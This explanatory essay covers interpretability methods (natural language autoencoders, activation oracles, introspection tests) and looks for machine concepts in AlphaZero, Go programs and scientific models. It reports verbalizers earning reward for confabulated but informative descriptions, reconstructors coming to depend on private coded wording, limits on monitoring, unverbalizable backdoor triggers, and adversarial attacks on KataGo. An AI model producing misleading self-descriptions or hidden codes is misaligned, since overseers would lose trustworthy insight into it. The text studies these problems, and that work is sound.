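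Even in the false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of the information the reconstructor needs. A normal description ends with a paragraph about the last token, and a version that the researchers trained on this paragraph alone reached 0.67. The rest of the description, about the text's subject and style, therefore added only about 0.03 to the score. Another version's descriptions began as attempts to quote the last 64 tokens and ended up as invented passages, often in roughly the right tone. It also scored 0.67.

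False details can also help the reconstructor if they vary consistently with the text. A verbalizer might write "James" whenever the text is about a man called Mike. The name is wrong, but it still indicates a man's first name.

Training does remove text that carries no information about the activation. In the warm start, Claude ended every guess with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. Because the demand was the same for every activation, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A false statement that varies between activations can help reconstruct them, and the reconstruction error does not penalize it for being false.

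A high FVE can also hide gaps in the description. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variation could be missing while the FVE is 0.99. The reconstructor can also fill in details that the description leaves out. If a description mentions a newspaper column, for instance, the reconstructor might fill in the typical line width based on other columns it was trained on. A nameless feature could therefore reappear in the rebuilt activation even if the description has no words for it. So an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that English captures 70% of what a model represents.

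### Which words does the reconstructor use?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their descriptions contained confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer produced the name of a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this pattern was noisy. They concluded that reinforcement learning was unlikely to be rewarding confabulation directly.

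The experiments on Qwen suggest the opposite. In the version with the normal warm start, the share of claims judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the FVE rose. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. The claims from the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, with 64% of those about themes judged plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The two sets of claims were also scored by different judges with different instructions.

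Sources disagree more sharply about which words in a description matter for reconstruction. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post, reports that about 90% of the specific details in one autoencoder's descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstruction therefore depended more on the details, though most were false, than on the topics and styles. However, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen, and only about 2% of the changes detectably affected reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive.

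These two results may be compatible. If a description mentions Bing Maps, Redmond and a software licence, replacing one of them still leaves two clues to the same subject, while replacing all three points the reconstructor to a different one. In either case, the score is little help in checking whether the text really mentioned Redmond.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much the reconstructor can help with that question. For activations from 40 conversations, he rebuilt an activation from each candidate description and checked which came closest to the real one. The verbalizer's own description, which he counted as true, beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, and the uncertainty around that figure includes the 50% expected by chance.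 A one-token edit turned the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstructor was already about 22 degrees off from the real activation.

A secret code between the two models did not cause the reconstructor's failure. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, which did little damage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But such codes can develop. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content he knew exactly, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Most of that wording worked only between the two models that had trained together, because a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use it.

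Two methods have made the descriptions more accurate. In the forum post, adding a reward for names and numbers that occur in the original text raised their share from 12% to 42% and left the FVE almost unchanged at about 0.42. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. But both methods check descriptions against the input text, so while they can stop a verbalizer from inventing a town, they can't confirm that it has correctly described a step in the model's computation.

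### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers train it on questions they already know the answers to, so it depends more on human concepts than a natural language autoencoder does. It can generalise to new questions, but a researcher still has to think of them. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about this.

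The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle's explanation for a reply about electronic locks was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

Oracles can still do better than natural language autoencoders on some tasks. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared methods for working out what three models had been fine-tuned to do, such as give bad medical advice, and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Oracles averaged 3.18, autoencoders 2.67, and an investigator that could only question the models 1.80. An older approach that needed no training scored highest, at 3.55.

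### Information that may not fit into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information in activations may be unverbalizable, meaning that the model can't express it in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains a model to show only in response to a certain trigger. The model might be unable to state the trigger, even though researchers could detect it in the model's internal workings. The team calls this concern speculative and reports that it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. But audits that rely on descriptions are unlikely to reveal information that the descriptions omit.

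The features that earlier sections described in mathematical terms would make a good test, because researchers know what to look for. For a direction v, such as one of the dials for addition, they could measure

FVE_v = 1 − E[(v·h − v·R(z))²] / E[(v·h − v·h̄)²].

If this were near 0 while the overall FVE was high, the descriptions would be missing the feature. If it were high, the researchers would still need to find out how the text conveyed the feature. They could have a person rewrite the description in plain English and give it to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. If that reconstructor could still recover the feature, the ordinary meaning of the words would be conveying it, unless the reconstructor had guessed it from the context.

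Even an accurate description covers only one activation at one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it gives no insight into the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms the model uses. For example, a verbalizer's output might show that a line of text is nearly full, but not how the model computed this.

### What can a model report about itself?

Researchers have also studied which internal states a model can put into words without the special training a verbalizer needs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses word directions like those in the Jacobian-space study described earlier. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, based on that direction's average effect over a thousand prompts on what the model writes now or later. The J-space consists of combinations of up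 to about 25 of these directions. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

The researchers then took the model's representations of concepts such as particular sports and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and before it answered, they swapped one part of that sport's representation for the same part of another's. Swapping the J-space parts put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so 5% of the time, and that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

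So a model seems able to report only a small part of what it represents. The other 90% isn't necessarily nameless, since it includes most of the representation of soccer. In another test, Sonnet continued a passage correctly in the past tense while the word "past" never appeared among the strongest J-space words. The word did appear once the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had been using a feature with an ordinary name, but in a form it couldn't yet report. The J-space is also built from single tokens, so a concept without a word could not have its own direction there.

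Natural language autoencoders seem to capture more of the activation than this reportable part. In the forum post on rewards, about 95% of the improvement in reconstruction during training lay outside the J-space. But false details or good guesses can improve reconstruction, so this doesn't mean that the descriptions put the rest of the activation into words.

Some apparent self-reports don't depend on the model's internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models saw sentences labelled according to the models' own activations and had to label new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input did at least as well as the models. In other experiments, models had detected when researchers added a direction to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt merely told the model to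 be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as tampering with their activations, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues came close to asking models about a nameless feature in one of their controls. They shuffled the labels before training the probe that defined the direction, so the direction no longer matched any obvious meaning. The models could label sentences along a direction that tracked right and wrong, but along the shuffled direction their accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label. A real feature may be easier to report than an arbitrary direction, because the model uses it. Repeating the experiment with directions that pass the causal tests, but that nobody has managed to label, would test this.

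## Did AlphaZero learn chess concepts that people did not have?

Programs that play chess and Go are good places to look for concepts that only machines have, because the best ones play far better than any person and some learned without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* tested one such program for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues searched the same program for concepts that people might lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest chess players.

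### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assumed that there is usually a reason for the preference, such as more active pieces, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in activation space. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same depth in a rejected line. They looked for the vector v that solves

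minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line. The preferred line must therefore score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. This is how the method puts into practice the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. (Read literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version also needs something like a minimum gap between the two scores.) For a plan that prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

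Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and at some depth it was (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both meet the condition, because 5 is greater than 3 and −1 is greater than −4. To narrow the choice, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one after its first move, its second and so on. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between those may have been arbitrary. But a real activation in the layer they used most has 16,384 numbers, so plenty of vectors can still fit one position by accident.

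The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers compared two versions of the program and kept positions where the two versions' networks preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. This selection favoured ideas that AlphaZero acquired late in training.

### More directions in AlphaZero's games

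To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, 17,184 of each. They then counted the independent directions the activations covered, a number called the rank. In layer 19, the last layer of the main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves, before any processing, had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so more varied boards alone don't explain the extra directions.

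The researchers treat this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not. The evidence is fairly weak, because a direction is not necessarily a concept, and the difference in layer 19 is only about 5%. AlphaZero's network also learned entirely from its own games, so it would not be surprising if it made finer distinctions among positions from those games than among positions from human games.

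### Two filters

Most candidate vectors were useless. Some fitted only one position, and others represented well-known ideas. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a vector only if another network could learn from it and if it seemed to be missing from human play.

For each vector, they collected other positions in which it also scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. These positions are called prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, taken from a point in training when it knew chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training then lowered

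Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where x runs over the training prototypes and KL measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's. Finally, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, a figure that the paper attributes to the strict choice of student.

The surviving concepts were easy for a network to learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, student networks reached a level of agreement that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the benefit didn't come merely from copying a stronger player.

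However, students trained on prototypes also did better than the others on random positions. The prototypes may therefore both illustrate a particular idea and be good training material in general, perhaps because they are difficult.

For the second filter, the researchers took the main directions in the human games, u^h, and the main directions in AlphaZero's games, u^a. They rebuilt each concept vector as well as possible from k directions of each kind:

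novelty = min‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ^h‖² − min‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ^a‖².

The weights β and γ are chosen to make each error as small as possible. The score is positive when AlphaZero's directions rebuild the vector better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score is biased upward because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games. Directions from those games would probably reconstruct the vectors slightly better than directions from human games, even if people knew the concepts well. A useful control would be to extract vectors for familiar concepts, such as a rook on an open file, from AlphaZero's games in the same way and count how many also passed as novel.

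### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

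In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues reported that the four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The version published in 2025 gives the number of puzzles, which makes it easier to see how small the experiment was.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
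| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. The published gain of 6 percentage points matches the preprint's score of 7 out of 16, whereas 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

The 2025 version also gives results for each of the 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The average agrees with the table (11 more puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. No set of whole-number changes with this pattern and total could have a standard error below about 0.32, so the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the seven that the published figures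 imply. Luck is still not the most likely explanation for the improvement, but it is harder to rule out.

### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose the square e3, a natural move because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre.

AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead, where Black can immediately attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster wanted. White gains from the detour because the pawn's move to h6 weakens the shelter around Black's king.

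A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. A queen is usually counted as 9 points and a knight and bishop as 6 together, so most players would avoid this exchange unless it led to a quick win. In AlphaZero's line, White has no quick win but keeps developing pieces and has the better position because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn were not on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

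Chess players have ordinary names for every part of this plan. They often provoke weaknesses, and they sometimes sacrifice queens. The researchers were surprised that the plan used a tiny weakness to justify a huge sacrifice with only a long-term reward.

The second published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king, which would open up the position. The grandmaster who saw it called the queen move "useful" but said the later pawn advance was "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

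Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that their description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. In a graph of relations between vectors, the concept is connected to familiar ones such as space (how much of the board a side controls) and recapturing pieces. These connections show which ideas tend to occur with the concept, but don't define it. The concept is a reasonable candidate for a nameless feature because its vector is known exactly but its meaning is still vague.

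### What the grandmasters may have learned

The grandmasters' improvement may not be specific to the concepts they were taught. Each player got a different set of concepts, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied the same number of AlphaZero puzzles from unrelated concepts before taking the final test. The student networks did have a comparison of this kind.

A likely alternative is that the first two phases taught the players what sort of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen quiet, counterintuitive solutions, a grandmaster might look past the natural move in the next puzzle without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility in the 2025 version. They argue that top players are less susceptible because such players routinely look for hidden ideas, but the researchers can't say how much the effect contributed.

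Puzzles also varied in difficulty. Random assignment prevents systematic bias towards easier puzzles in the final phase, but each phase had four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could produce most of a player's gain. The researchers mention overthinking as another influence on the scores. In a summary of the 2025 version on an Oxford research group's website, Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and the result a proof of concept.

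It is also unclear whether the ideas were new to people. The novelty score compares games, and people don't play everything they know. A trainer might understand a long-term queen sacrifice but advise against it because one inaccurate move afterwards would lose. Such an idea would be rare in human games and could pass the filter. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who has limited time and energy, while AlphaZero's training rewards the best move whoever the opponent is.

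The researchers also define superhuman knowledge broadly, to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as well as knowledge that people lack completely. In the 2025 version they add that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex chess idea resembles a more general one that players already know. They speculate that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies in a given position and how it combines them. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

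On this reading, AlphaZero combines familiar chess concepts in unfamiliar ways. The experiment gives some evidence that such combinations exist and that experts can learn to recognise them, but little evidence for a basic chess concept wholly unlike any human one.

Another chess network might offer further evidence of concepts that people did not have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But a network may simply discard information after using it, as AlphaZero appeared to do with threats. The fall in accuracy shows that the human concepts became harder to detect,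 but it doesn't show what replaced them.

### What Go players learned from machines

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. This figure measures how unusual the move was among human players. It doesn't show whether the move came from a new concept, because a familiar idea applied in an unfamiliar place can also produce a rare move.

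Professional players felt that they had missed something important. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of the program in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself, beat that version 89–11.

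In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had improved little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong Go programs in 2016 and 2017.

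Professional players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves became much better. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored on average 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

Players might have only memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although players can't have memorised those positions, because 99% of openings are unique by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. These results suggest that players learned something general, though not necessarily a concept they could state. A player who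 had absorbed many examples might also make better moves in similar positions by habit.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers who had access did.

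It is less clear how far the programs changed human ideas. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games that people played against each other between 1600 and 2024. He mainly tracked the first two moves, which largely determine a game's opening family. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new families appeared. Experiments by young Japanese professionals in the early 1930s had produced far more variety.

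The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Shin and colleagues looked for new sequences anywhere in the first 60 moves, so a better reply in one corner counts as novel. Beheim looked at the broad plan, which changed much less. Programs that had learned without human games also favored many of the openings that people already used. Beheim concludes that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary in 1916 but was not necessarily so in 2016.

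The Go results agree fairly well with the chess results. Go players got better at judging when to use particular moves, and kept most of their existing framework. However, neither study of Go looked inside a program, so they can't show whether the players' new judgements match concepts in the network.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Superhuman programs can also fail where an ordinary player would not. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

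The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateurs. In Go, players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group and gradually surrounds it. KataGo fails to save the group in time, and losing it usually decides the game.

More calculation only partly protects KataGo. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out and could consistently beat the programs without a computer's help during the game.

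KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new adversaries could still win with larger rings or different shapes inside them. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After KataGo was trained further on the new attacks, another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. People can easily handle all of these shapes.

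This is reasonable evidence that people have a concept KataGo lacks. Such a concept would belong in H−M, the part of Schut and colleagues' diagram for knowledge that only humans have. A person who knows that surrounded stones can be captured applies the rule to a ring without special practice. KataGo clearly has something close to this concept, since it handles ordinary groups better than any human. Its version may match the human one in nearly every game it played against itself and differ only for rings, much as "green" and "grue" match on every emerald examined so far. Or the network may represent the danger correctly but fail to use that representation in a later step. Winning games against KataGo can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing a probe for surrounded groups separately on rings and on ordinary shapes might.

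KataGo isn't the only Go program with this weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero trained for Go. The attack won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used a moderate amount.

These failures are also a reason for caution about the chess experiment. The student networks and the grandmasters got credit for choosing AlphaZero's move, whether or not it was the best one. AlphaZero usually chooses excellent moves, but a consistent misjudgement could also form a vector, pass to a student and be absent from human games. Researchers could test for this by having strong chess programs of a different design play on from both the grandmasters' original moves and the ones they learned, to see whether the new moves lead to better results.

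## Have scientific discoveries been read out of trained models?

Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero's activations as well as in its moves. Other researchers hope to do the same with networks trained on proteins, genomes and medical data, which may have learned patterns that no scientist has noticed.

A model can also contribute to science through its output. If a model writes a proof, mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the model's activations. The proof may be a major discovery, but obtaining it doesn't require anyone to understand what the model has learned.

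In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes a different hope, called microscope AI. Researchers would train a network on data about some part of the world, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. Part of the appeal is safety, because people would make the decisions and the network would never have to act. The plan works only if people can understand what they find, so features without names could be a serious obstacle.

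A claimed discovery of this kind should pass four tests:

1. Researchers found the pattern in the network's internals, and not only in its answers.
2. They put it into terms that people can understand and apply.
3. Nobody knew about it before.
4. It holds in new data when people measure it directly, without using the network.

### Physical laws

The method is easiest to check where the right answer is already known. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks to predict how simulated particles move. For each pair of particles, the network computes a short list of numbers called a message. It adds up the messages that each particle receives and turns the total into an acceleration:

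aᵢ = V(xᵢ, Σⱼ M(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

Here xᵢ stands for the properties of particle i, such as its position and mass, and M and V are small networks. Forces add up in the same way, so M can work by learning the force between two particles. The researchers kept the messages short, which left little space for other information.

They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. If the messages double when either mass doubles and fall to a quarter when the distance doubles, the search would find that m₁m₂/r² fits. The method recovered force laws that the researchers had built into the simulations.

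Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this approach to 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They extracted a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also worked out the masses. But the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so the network had much less to learn than Newton had to discover.

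Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network on a detailed simulation of dark matter, which astronomers know only through its gravity. They then extracted a new formula from the network. It predicts how concentrated the dark matter is at a given place from the masses of nearby structures. The formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. This is a good sign that the formula captured something general about the simulation, though real dark matter may behave differently.

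Symbolic regression can only combine quantities that researchers supply, but useful combinations sometimes become concepts, as mass times velocity became momentum. The dark matter formula would contain a new concept in this sense if part of it proved useful for other problems.

### Missing labels in a protein database

Biology is a harder case because nobody expects a protein to follow a formula with two or three variables. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) describes the hope of learning biology from such models as "studying the model to study the biology".

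In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2. At each of the model's six layers, they turned an activation of 320 numbers into 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins, such as the places where other molecules bind. They counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score for that concept was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

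Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no latents matched a concept, although hundreds still each responded to a single type of amino acid. This is reassuring because label scores for text models had often failed a similar check.

Simon and Zou deliberately counted a latent as finding a domain if it was active anywhere in that domain. One latent was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside these domains, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so scoring each amino acid separately would give an F1 of about 0.02. Scoring by domain raised this to 1. That makes sense for finding domains, but it means a "match" can be much narrower than the concept it matches.

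Some apparent mistakes by the latents turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One latent marked a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, recorded the pattern in that protein. A second latent pointed to a missing label for a region called peptidase S1, which other databases also confirmed.

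These cases show that the latents can find real errors, but biologists already had the missing information. A review on PREreview, a website for comments on preprints, says the labels could probably also have come from BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences. The review asks whether the latents can label proteins that such tools miss.

Another latent comes closer to a discovery. It pointed to possible binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium in some bacterial enzymes where nobody had labelled them. Simon and Zou inferred the locations from a similar protein with known sites, and they say the locations need further validation. If laboratory work confirmed them, biologists would learn new locations for a kind of site they already understand.

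### A virus detector in a genome model

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a latent associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The latent was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. This suggests that it responds to viral DNA more generally, not just to whole prophages.

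Goodfire collaborated on the model, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, so a test by an outside group is particularly useful. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it clearly marked the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After the researchers smoothed and filtered its activity, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

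The latent therefore corresponds to a real biological category, but only roughly. The category isn't new, and biologists have better ways of finding its members.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the published records. They found 305 regions that were flagged by at least two DNA models but absent from the records, and reviewed them all by hand. Only 22 were likely to be viral, and another 92 possibly were. Many of the rest seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which can look much like a virus. One of the best examples was a region of about 44,000 DNA letters with eight genes for building or filling the head of a virus and ten for its tail.

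These regions came from the models' predictions, so they are discoveries by output. Agreement between models did not remove the need to check the genes. Of the regions that ten or more models flagged, nine were likely to be viral, but ten showed only weak signs of it.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The boldest claim of a discovery from a model's internals concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model, Pleiades, on DNA sequences and methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to tell people with Alzheimer's from those without it, using blood samples from 81 people.

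Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what the classifier relied on. The researchers expected it to be mainly methylation, which earlier work had linked to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

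To test this without the model, Goodfire computed seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the patients and kept the 11 measures that were useful in at least 90 resamples. With so many candidates and so few patients, some measures would probably fit by luck, so the important test was on 25 people from a separate study.

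| Measures used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the intervals are wide and overlap substantially. The data are compatible with both a strong test for Alzheimer's and a nearly useless one. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a set of patients with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it doesn't detect just any brain disease.

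In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire describes the result as a "previously-unknown class" of biomarkers, and in *Life Sciences* it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. But the basic link between fragment length and Alzheimer's was already in the literature. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews an exploratory study that found less DNA at two of the usual lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs (the units of DNA length), in the blood of people with Alzheimer's than in that of healthy older people. The total amount of DNA was similar in both groups.

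Other studies differ on how strong the link is. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares et al., 2025) compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no statistically significant difference in median DNA fragment length (167 and 165 base pairs). A median over all the DNA in a sample can hide changes in particular regions, so this result doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's.

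Larger studies give more support to the general idea. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports detecting Alzheimer's from fragment patterns in a group of 645 older people. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reports fragment changes across a range of diseases in a study of 1,576 people, some of whom had neurodegenerative conditions. Neither study tested Goodfire's 11 measures, and no outside group appears to have tested them yet. Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer, so the companies' own results aren't enough to settle the question.

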